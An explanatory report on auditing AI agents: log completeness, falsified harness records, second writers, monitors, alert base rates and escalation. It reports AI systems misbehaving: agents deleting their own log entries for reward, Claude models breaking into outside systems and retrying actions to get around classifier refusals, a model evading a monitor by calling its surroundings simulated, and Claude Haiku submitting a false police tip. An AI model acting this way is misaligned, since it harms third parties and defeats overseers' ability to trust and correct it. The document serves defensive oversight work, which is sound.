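One unapproved refund contradicts the shop's claim that every refund was approved, even if half the log is missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved refund. But when the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the log of approvals has to be complete. Otherwise, the auditor might take a lost approval record to mean that nobody approved the refund.

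Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each email beforehand, through a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor receives one log each from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

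| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable | Settings do not show what the agent sent |
| An email on 4 March that appears in all three logs | Complied | The server logged the approval four seconds before the gateway logged delivery, with the same recipient and fingerprint |
| The email on 6 March to a press address | Violation, which contradicts the claim for March | The agent logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant |
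| An email from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable | The grant may have been in the lost log |
| An email that the gateway logged and the agent did not | Undecidable | Nobody can tell who sent it |

In the last case, the agent's log is correctly signed, has an intact hash chain and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the agent's log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the account. The gateway could settle this in future by recording which program sent each email.

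Zhao made these records for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits. The proof shows that an omission would be invisible, but it doesn't show how often harnesses omit things or whether an experienced reader might sense that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues studied both questions in *Hearsay*.

### A harness that writes false records

The experiment ran five harnesses for coding agents on fourteen small programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a public set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each used in 140 runs. GPT-5.5 was used in 84, on three of the harnesses. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

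In a separate test, the team added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it over the false log.

Some harnesses also lose records without any such interference. The team compared 365 unaltered logs from its experiments with a separate record of the same runs and found 33 that looked complete but would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, which discards a model's reply if it contains several tool calls. The team had earlier searched sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record from which an outsider could discover such a gap.

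### File names missing from Microsoft's audit log

Commercial audit logs have had similar gaps. Companies use Microsoft's audit log to find out who has opened a confidential file. According to Microsoft's documentation, when someone uses its AI assistant, Copilot, the log entry should refer to every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that uses this log and noticed that some entries were wrong. Korman describes the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not include a link to it, Copilot did so, but the log did not show that it had accessed the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way. The same omission could also happen by accident, as it did to Korman.

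Korman calls the resulting log empty. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the audit event did not capture the file's name. The log therefore seems to have shown that a conversation took place but not what Copilot read. Nian and colleagues would count such an action as covered but not recoverable. A company searching its log for everyone who opened a salary file would not find such an entry.

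Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which promised a full fix by 17 August. Korman then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. According to Korman, Microsoft replied that it issues these "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach them automatically. It later added that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". In a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to tell customers.

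Microsoft could have fixed the problem earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. When Office 365 IT Pros tried a similar request after the fix, the log listed the files. The fix applies to new entries, though, and customers who don't know about the flaw have no reason to doubt the old ones.

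A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the audit log did not record four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's documentation said it would. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the logging of its conversations, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously, without leaving a record of any of these steps. Microsoft fixed all four omissions by October. In later tests, two of the four actions were again logged only sometimes or not at all, and in March 2026 Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

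Datadog found the gap by carrying out each documented action, waiting 24 hours and looking for the entries. Any operator can do the same, and a weekly test can reveal that the software has stopped logging a type of event. The test won't catch an operator who leaves out selected events, because that operator will make sure the test events appear.

### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues gave the logs from their experiment to three AI models and a panel of people. The logs helped in working out what had gone wrong. With the log, the output of the failing test and the final code changes, the models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of the runs that Claude had driven. With only the final code, they identified it in at most 17 per cent.

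The readers did much worse at noticing changes to the logs. The team took 115 logs and made one change to a copy of each, such as removing a message, adding one, or turning a failed test into a passed one. It kept only changes subtle enough that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking the altered one. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs noticed | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
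|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini scored 85 per cent, but it flagged so many logs that its warnings would be of little use. Claude performed best overall but missed half of the changes.

Omissions were particularly hard to detect. The team asked two of the models whether aider's logs were faithful accounts. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the faithful logs than of the incomplete ones. Both did far better with the invented sentence, which Claude detected in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. That sentence described a test for which the log contained no output, so the models had a contradiction to find. Newer models may get better at finding contradictions, but a well-formed log with a missing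 reply may not contain any.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. So if a model reviews an agent's log, someone also needs to check its claim that the evidence supports the agent's account.

### How a second writer works

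A second writer is a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. An auditor can then reconcile the two, which means looking for every entry of each record in the other. Suppose the payment company gives the auditor its own list of the shop's refunds:

| Order | Harness's log | Payment company's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1093 | €620 | €620 | The records agree |
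| A-1101 | No entry | €180 | The harness left out a refund |
| A-1107 | €95 | No entry | The harness invented a refund, or the request never arrived |
| A-1112 | €40 | €400 | One of the records has the wrong amount |

The auditor has to compare the logs in both directions. An auditor who only looked up the harness's entries in the payment company's log would miss order A-1101, and one who only did the reverse would miss A-1107. The two logs also need a shared identifier for each refund, because two refunds of €180 on the same day are otherwise easy to confuse.

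A coding agent often has no counterparty like the payment company, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer around the harness. Because every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, they had a separate program log all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They call this record the ledger. The harness could not write to it, and in the GPT-5.5 runs the harness could reach the network only through the logging program.

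One check looked for model messages and tool results that were in the ledger but missing from the harness's log. The other looked for entries in the harness's log that had no match in the ledger. Both checks used simple rules, so the comparison did not depend on anyone's judgement. Each log format needed 15 to 26 lines of code and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

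### How well the comparison worked

The two checks found all 28 falsehoods in aider's logs. That was an easy test, because the team knew what it had falsified. The checks also found 109 of the changes in 115 altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, which the team had not used to write the rules.

The checks raised false alarms on 37 of 115 unaltered logs when they used only the exemptions that the team had named in advance. The number fell to one after the team added more exemptions, but the team had already read those logs, so the drop is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on new ones.

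The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. They reported missing entries in 15 of the unaltered logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls.

The team also gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 50 logs, in two rounds. It never succeeded with new text, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence elsewhere in the log passed, because the check tested only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from another harness, cline.

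### What the ledger could not see

A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the team had the harness change any failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the harness's log. The ledger also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to show whether it succeeded or failed. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

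The ledger still has gaps. The harness never sends the output of the last tool call back to the model, so the ledger contains only that call's exit code. The check for invented entries does not cover the instructions that the harness writes. A ledger entry shows only that the model made a statement, and the statement may be false.

The operator also runs the ledger and could rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could ask the provider for the same copies. The copies would not show which commands the harness ran, however, and providers may not keep them until a dispute ends.

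The experiment covered short coding tasks under one operator. An agent that negotiates contracts for a month would act through many more services, and someone would have to find a second writer for each.

### A gateway that every action must pass

For most business agents, the simplest way to get a second record is to put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway receives each request, decides whether to allow it and writes its own record. If the shop gives the payment password only to the gateway, the harness cannot send a refund without going through it. If the harness also has the password, it can send refunds directly, and the gateway's log can miss them just as the harness's own log can.

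The gateway also has to save its record before it allows the action. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this rule on Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers only after the database has saved it.

Shaw sent about 156,000 requests in 70 runs while crashing, freezing or slowing down parts of the system. The chain contained every decision that the agent's software received. For comparison, Shaw changed one setting so that the database confirmed each record shortly before writing it to disk. In five runs with a crash, seven decisions that the software had already received disappeared. The hash chains still passed verification because the missing records were the newest ones.

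Under this rule, the chain may list actions that never took place. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's software and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An auditor who finds "refund allowed" in the gateway's log still needs the payment company's record to know whether any money moved.

Saving each record first also limits speed. On a laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, which is more than enough for the shop but could be too slow for a large bank. The operator has to configure the agent's software to refuse an action when no decision arrives. Under Oathpost's default setting, the action goes ahead and the software records that it ran without a decision.

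### Attested hardware

A gateway that the operator runs is independent of the harness but not of the operator. Outsiders need to trust the operator less if the recorder runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such hardware supports remote attestation, which gives an outsider cryptographic proof that a machine is running specific, unmodified code. If the shop secretly changed its gateway to leave out some refunds, the proof would no longer match the published version.

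*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system called Omega, which checks an agent's calls to tools and other agents against a policy. The check runs in a component that the agent cannot bypass or change. Omega writes the log in protected memory and returns the relevant part to the user with each result, so the user already has a copy if a dispute arises later.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes using hardware to stop an agent from bypassing the recorder. The keys that the agent needs for outside services stay inside a security chip, and only a separate signing program can use them. Every action that requires a key must therefore go through the signing program, which records whether it signed or refused. Each signed request also carries the latest value of the program's hash chain, so the receiving services collect evidence of what the log contained. Ganesan has not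 yet built a full version.

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code keeps good records. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, SWE-agent ran exactly as released, so an attestation would have confirmed the code while the log still lacked the dropped tool calls. Attestation is of little use until someone has examined the recorder's code. It also covers only the copy of the agent inside the protected environment, so a dishonest operator could run another copy elsewhere. The payment company can block that copy's requests by accepting only those signed with a key that never leaves the attested gateway.

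| Second writer | What it records well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other party, such as a payment company | Requests it received and what it did with them | Everything the agent did elsewhere |
| A ledger of model traffic and processes | The model's replies, commands and changed files | The content of the last tool output |
| A gateway | Requests and its decisions about them | Actions by another route, and whether an allowed action took place |
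| A signer with keys in hardware | Actions that need a key | Local actions, such as editing a file |
| An attested recorder | Whatever its published code captures | Faults in that code, and agents running outside the protected environment |

An operator can also switch a recorder off. Ganesan's signer would send signed heartbeats, so an interruption would leave a visible gap, but the gap would not show what the agent did in the meantime.

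For the shop, the payment company's log is probably the best choice. The company already keeps it, the shop cannot edit it, and it covers the actions that cost money. An auditor can compare it with the harness's log without special hardware. The contract should give the auditor the right to see the payment company's log, because Zhao's definition requires records that the auditor can obtain.

### Estimating how many actions are missing

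Sometimes every available log has gaps. An auditor may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the shop's software logs contain 90 refunds, and its order database shows 60 orders as refunded at the end of the month. The database misses refunds that someone later reversed. There are 54 refunds in both sources, 36 only in the logs and 6 only in the database. The estimate for refunds in neither source is:

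36 × 6 ÷ 54 = 4

The database contains 54 of the 90 logged refunds, or 60 per cent, and six refunds that were not logged. If those six are also 60 per cent of all unlogged refunds, there were ten unlogged refunds, four of which are in neither source. Adding these four to the 96 refunds found in at least one source gives an estimated total of 100.

Theodoro (2026) tested the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward the logs. On average, 6.8 per cent of actions were missing from every log. The method's 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of them after the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent.

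The method needs sources that fail for different reasons. When Theodoro used only the two software logs, which had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In simulations, the method also failed when the logs lost more of the actions that the final state of the system did not show. With a fifth more of these losses, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time and was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

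A dishonest operator would try to produce this pattern by hiding the refunds that no other source shows. Theodoro's replay test did not include deliberate deletion, but Theodoro cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when this raised their reward, sometimes without being asked. The method is therefore better suited to measuring accidental losses than to catching fraud. It also gives only the number of missing records. If four refunds are missing, the auditor does not know which customers received them or whether a supervisor approved them, so the shop's claim about November remains undecidable.

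## How are records analysed, and when should an alarm be raised?

Suppose the shop's refund agent pays €740 without approval, and every log records the payment correctly. People may still miss it, because the shop's systems write 200,000 other records the same day. A program has to search the records for signs of trouble, and the shop has to decide which signs justify interrupting a person.

### Fixed rules, profiles and attack sequences

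The Common Criteria divide automatic analysis into levels, starting with fixed rules. A rule can concern a single event, such as a refund above €500 without a matching approval, or an accumulation of events, such as five refusals for the same customer within an hour. Rules need little computing power, and a reviewer can see why an alert appeared. However, they find only what someone anticipated. For example, a customer who knows about the €500 limit can avoid that rule by asking for €499 several times.

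A second method compares current behaviour with a profile of what is normal for a user or a group of users. If the agent usually pays about 3,000 refunds a day, a day with 6,000 would cause an alert even if each refund was within its limit. This can reveal an attack that nobody foresaw, but it will also flag legitimate increases, such as a rise in refunds after Christmas. Profiles of AI agents are harder to maintain than profiles of staff, because a model update can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight. An attacker can also avoid an alert by increasing the number of refunds slowly enough for the profile to adjust.

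At the most demanding levels, a program checks the records for known signs of attack, including sequences of events that may involve several users. At the shop, a customer might send a link, and the agent then opens the page, changes the account that receives the refund, and pays the refund. Each step happens every day for innocent reasons, but all four rarely happen in that order within ten minutes. The program can recognise the sequence only if the records share a task identifier and their order is reliable.

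### Language models as monitors

These methods work on fields such as amounts and times. They can't determine whether a customer's story justified a refund, or whether an agent understood that it was doing something forbidden. A language model can read the whole transcript of a run and judge such questions, though its results are less predictable than a rule's.

Two studies from 2025 tested how well AI models of the time could detect misbehaviour by other models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating in another's work on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which agents attempt a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, the best monitor rated a sabotaged run as more suspicious than an innocent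 one 87 per cent of the time. Newer models read transcripts better but still raise false alarms. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the most careful model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unaltered logs.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four real incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents to find out whether its monitors would have caught them. The table shows the share of actions that two of the monitors flagged, one that checks each action before it runs and one that reads transcripts afterwards.

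| Model in the incident | Flagged before the action | Flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to catch the incident |

A monitor can catch an incident without flagging every action in it. If it flags half of the actions at random, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of flagging at least one in an incident of ten actions. But a monitor's mistakes are often not random. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the second monitor therefore classified nearly all its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50 per cent.

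Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the incident involving the internal research model. It caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing in the tool calls or results. Baker and colleagues also found the reasoning useful, so an operator should probably run the monitor both with and without it, and investigate if either run raises an alert. This doubles the compute needed for monitoring and produces more false alarms.

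Monitors can also look for problems that nobody has defined. OpenAI uses reasoning models to read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, even if the users haven't realised it. At the shop, one such sign might be a customer asking the same question three times in different words.

A monitor can only check the runs it receives. Outside testers found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI then extended it.

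### Nineteen true alerts among a thousand false ones

A monitor with impressive test results can still be nearly useless if violations are rare. Suppose a large retailer's agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are violations. The monitor detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless actions:

- True alerts: 20 × 95% = 19
- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

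Only 19 of the 1,019 alerts, or about 2 per cent, are real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes 85 hours a day, which is the work of 11 people.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, also using the example of 20 suspicious records in a million. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

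where p is the share of actions that are violations, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. A perfect detection rate would add one true alert a day to the retailer's 19 and leave the thousand false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 900 of them.

Twenty violations in a million is a plausible rate. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 100 in a million of the model's replies, and clear dishonesty in fewer than two in a million. The true rates may be higher, because these figures include only what the monitoring caught.

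### Second reviews and narrower rules

The retailer could send every alert to a second, slower monitor before a person sees it. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 37 alerts a day, nearly half of them true, and can check them in about three hours.

Another option is to monitor fewer actions. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are payments, and these include 15 of the 20 violations. Applying the original monitor to payments alone gives about 14 true alerts and 10 false ones.

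| Method | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all actions | 19 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| The same, with a tenth of the false alarms | 19 | 100 | 16% | 1 |
| A second review of each alert | 17 | 20 | 46% | 3 |
| One monitor for payments only | 14 | 10 | 59% | 6 |

Both remedies shorten the list but miss more violations. The second review works this well only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If they use the same model and read the same text, a misleading sentence that causes an error in the first will probably cause the same error in the second. Pairing a language model with a fixed rule or a check against the payment company's log works better.

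The retailer should use exact rules first, where they exist. A program that compares every refund above €500 with the list of approvals will raise almost no false alarms if the records are complete. The retailer can then use the language model to look for violations that no rule describes.

Anthropic searched its old records in two stages for more incidents like the four break-ins. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search would find unknown ones.

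A first stage can also discard the wrong records. Anthropic's earlier search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed another set from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while collecting records for the evaluation organisation METR, and they contained the fourth incident, a break-in that had happened seven months earlier.

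### When people stop responding to alarms

Of the retailer's 1,019 alerts, 98 per cent were false alarms. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

Hospitals have studied the problem for years. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the alarms of bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days in 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 89 per cent were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 incidents involving alarms between 2009 and mid-2012, 80 of which ended in death. In some cases, staff had wrongly switched an alarm off.

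In computer security, the best-known case of staff not acting on alerts is the 2013 theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Target's detection software flagged the intruders' malicious programs before most of the data left the company. Its security staff reviewed the alerts but decided they didn't need immediate action, so the detection didn't prevent the theft. It isn't certain that alert fatigue was to blame.

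Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, including some that let a model cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

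Monitors that raise too many alarms may also be switched off where they matter most. Anthropic's standard cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it replayed. But the company did not use them in cybersecurity tests, because those tests consist of simulated attacks, which the classifiers constantly flag.

An operator can measure its reviewers' attention by inserting a few invented violations into their queue and counting how many they catch. It should also write an audit record for each dismissal, with the reviewer's name and reason, and have a second person check a sample of the dismissals. If reviewers keep dismissing alerts from the same rule, the operator should fix or remove the rule.

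### Severity and escalation

Most alerts don't need an immediate response. Sato's draft format for governance records assigns each trigger one of four severity levels. The table pairs some of the format's triggers with comparable events at the shop and lists a suggested response to each.

| Severity | Trigger in the draft | Similar event at the shop | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An action differs from the one the agent declared | The agent declares a refund of €620 and sends €740 | Suspend refunds and phone the person on duty |
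| High | The system approves a request automatically | A refund goes through because no supervisor answered | Send a message that someone must answer within the hour |
| Medium | Three or more escalations to a person in one session | The agent asks for help three times about one order | Review the session the same day |
| Low | An escalation without a recorded policy reason | An approval record lacks the policy version | Add it to a weekly list |

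The fixed levels make alerts predictable, but a trivial mismatch ranks as high as an expensive one. The shop could also consider the amount, for example by treating any unapproved refund above €5,000 as critical.

Sato requires the monitoring component to create an alert before it answers the agent, so the agent cannot take its next step before the alert exists. If the declared action and the real one differ, the session may not continue until a person has resolved the mismatch. Audit alerts must also go to people who do not decide on escalated requests. Otherwise a supervisor who wrongly approved a refund could be the only person to receive the alert about it.

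The log records when an alert fires, when it reaches someone and when that person acknowledges it. The shop can use these records to escalate. If nobody acknowledges a critical alert within ten minutes, for example, the system can phone the next person on the list. An investigator can also use the records to tell whether the alarm failed or a person ignored it.

### Automatic responses and the cost of a false halt

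An agent can send dozens of refunds before a person has read the first alert, so some responses have to be automatic. The 1999 edition of the Common Criteria asks for the "least disruptive actions" when the product detects a possible violation. For the refund agent, the options in order of disruption would be:

1. Block the single refund and tell the agent why.
2. Hold the refund until a supervisor approves it.
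3. Suspend the agent's permission to issue refunds.
4. End the agent's current task.
5. Stop every copy of the agent.

Blocking a single action may not be enough. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can refuse an action, but the agent can then try another. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with this classifier, the model often tried similar actions to get around the refusal, and the classifier blocked those too. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code prompts the user to decide what to do. In August, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its own high-risk tests. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access.

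Suspending a permission is often the best compromise, because the agent can continue to answer questions. But the suspension may not take effect at once, because some payment tools check only a token's signature and expiry, and will accept the agent's token until it expires. The shop should use tokens that last only minutes, or have the tool check with the authorisation server before each large payment.

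False halts do harm too. If the retailer stopped an agent at every alert from its first monitor, it would wrongly stop one about every 86 seconds. A halt during a payment can leave the retailer unsure whether the money went out, and a customer who learns which phrases trigger a halt can shut the service down. The security company McAfee caused a much larger false halt in April 2010, when an update made its antivirus software treat an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and remove it. Computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations.

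An automatic response should depend on how reliable the alarm is and how much disruption stopping would cause. The system can safely suspend refunds when an exact rule detects a missing approval, but it might only hold the next large payment for a supervisor when a language model flags activity as suspicious. Before stopping an agent, the system should save the harness's memory and the records still waiting in its buffer, since a restart could destroy them.

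Automatic responses can also cause a problem during training, because a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor stops it may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training so as not to encourage this.

### Missing heartbeats

All these methods analyse only the records that arrive. An intruder who stops the logger produces no suspicious records, so the audit server should also raise an alarm when heartbeats are missing.

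The operator must decide how many missed heartbeats to tolerate. Suppose the shop's machine sends one every minute and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. An alarm at the first miss would go off falsely about 14 times a day. An alarm after three misses in a row would go off falsely about once every two years, but would delay detection by roughly three minutes. Real networks tend to lose several messages together, so false alarms will be more common, but three misses is a reasonable place to start.

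The severity of the alarm should depend on whether the agent is still acting. If the heartbeats stop and the payment company receives no more refund requests, the machine has probably crashed. If refund requests keep arriving, the agent is spending money without a record, and the shop should immediately suspend the agent's permission to issue refunds.

An alarm system can fail silently as well. If the shop triggers a harmless test alarm every week, staff will notice when one does not arrive.

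### A false police tip, found after eleven weeks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that Claude filled in the form and said it might have information about one of the cases. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

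Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that, describes four kinds of unintended action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

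Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and notified each agency involved.

Anthropic investigated late, but the records still let it establish which model had sent the tip, when, and during what task. The police then found the tip in the website's own records, which Anthropic did not control. Those records showed that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead while Anthropic's files contained the explanation.

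The delay came from how Anthropic used its records. The company acknowledged in its August report that, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It discovered the new cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

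A simple rule might have caught the tip on the day, such as one that held every form an agent tried to submit to a website outside an approved list. A rule limited to official government addresses would have missed it, because the police site's address ends in ".com". The broader rule might also have produced many alerts about harmless forms, since the assignment was to perform tasks on random pages. Anthropic could have avoided most of these alerts by having the agent work on copies of the pages.

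Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Сизов adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and in August it had already extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. Cutting off access prevents false tips more reliably than any alarm, but only in tests. Customers use Claude on the live web, so there Anthropic still has to rely on the model's training and on monitors that catch problems in time.

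## How can people read millions of records?

The shop would need about 70 reviewers to read its records in full. Alarms flag single events, but an investigator also has to understand how events are related. Audit reduction means filtering, grouping and summarising the records until a person can see those relationships.

*AU-7 Audit Record Reduction and Report Generation*, which reproduces NIST's control, describes reduction as organising log information into a summary that is more meaningful to analysts. A reduction tool must support both routine reviews and investigations after an incident, without altering the original content or time order of the records. STIG Viewer's *The Central Log Server must be configured to perform audit reduction* (2024) explains that investigators can no longer use altered records for forensic analysis. Reduction should therefore produce a separate, shorter view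 and leave the archive unchanged.

Even a careful tool can put events in the wrong order if timestamps are too coarse, as Tenable's *Catalina* notes. In the refund example, the request (r1) and the refusal (r2) are seven milliseconds apart, so a report that rounds times to the second may list the refusal first unless it also uses the link from r2 to r1.

A related control, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, requires organisations to review their records at set intervals and report the findings to named people. An organisation with a good reduction tool still fails this requirement if nobody reads the tool's output.

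### Five ways to shorten a log

| Technique | Example at the shop | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting by field | Show only refunds above €500 | A customer who asked for €499 four times |
| Removing duplicates | Replace 400 identical time-out errors with one line, a count, and the first and last times | Whether the errors came in bursts |
| Grouping into sessions | Put the 20 or so records of each complaint together | One person complaining from five accounts |
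| Tracing causes | Start from one refund and keep only the records that could have influenced it | Influences that no component recorded |
| Summarising in plain language | "The limit check refused €740, and a supervisor approved €620" | Anything the summariser left out |

Ordinary software can do the first three if the records have structured fields, which accounted for the difference in the Agent Flight Recorder searches. Grouping also needs a shared task identifier. Grouping gathers the shop's 200,000 daily records into 10,000 complaints, and selecting by field might cut those to the 30 that involved a large refund.

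### Tracing causes in a provenance graph

A provenance graph shows how information moved through a system. Its points represent programs, files, network connections and the like, and its arrows represent events, such as a program reading a file. An investigator can trace backward from a harmful event to its possible causes, or forward from a break-in to everything it may have affected. To explain the wardrobe refund, a program would start at the payment and follow the arrows back to the approval, the agent's request, the customer's message and the order history. It can leave out events after the payment and anything with no path leading to the payment.

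Graphs of whole computers are huge, so researchers have looked for arrows they can remove. Causality-preserving reduction merges repeated events when doing so doesn't change the answer to a causal question. If the agent reads the refund policy 50 times and nobody edits the policy in between, one arrow can stand for all 50 readings. If someone edits it after the 30th reading, the graph needs two arrows, because the later readings may have had a different effect. LogGC discards entries about short-lived objects that influenced nothing else, such as a temporary file that no other program opened.

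*A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) reports that LogGC removed 92.89 per cent of audit logs on client machines and 97.35 per cent on servers. Causality-preserving reduction removed at most 77 per cent. If the shop's log shrank as much as the client logs, about 14,000 of its 200,000 daily records would remain. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each would still need about 40 hours, so pruning is more useful for automated searches than for human review.

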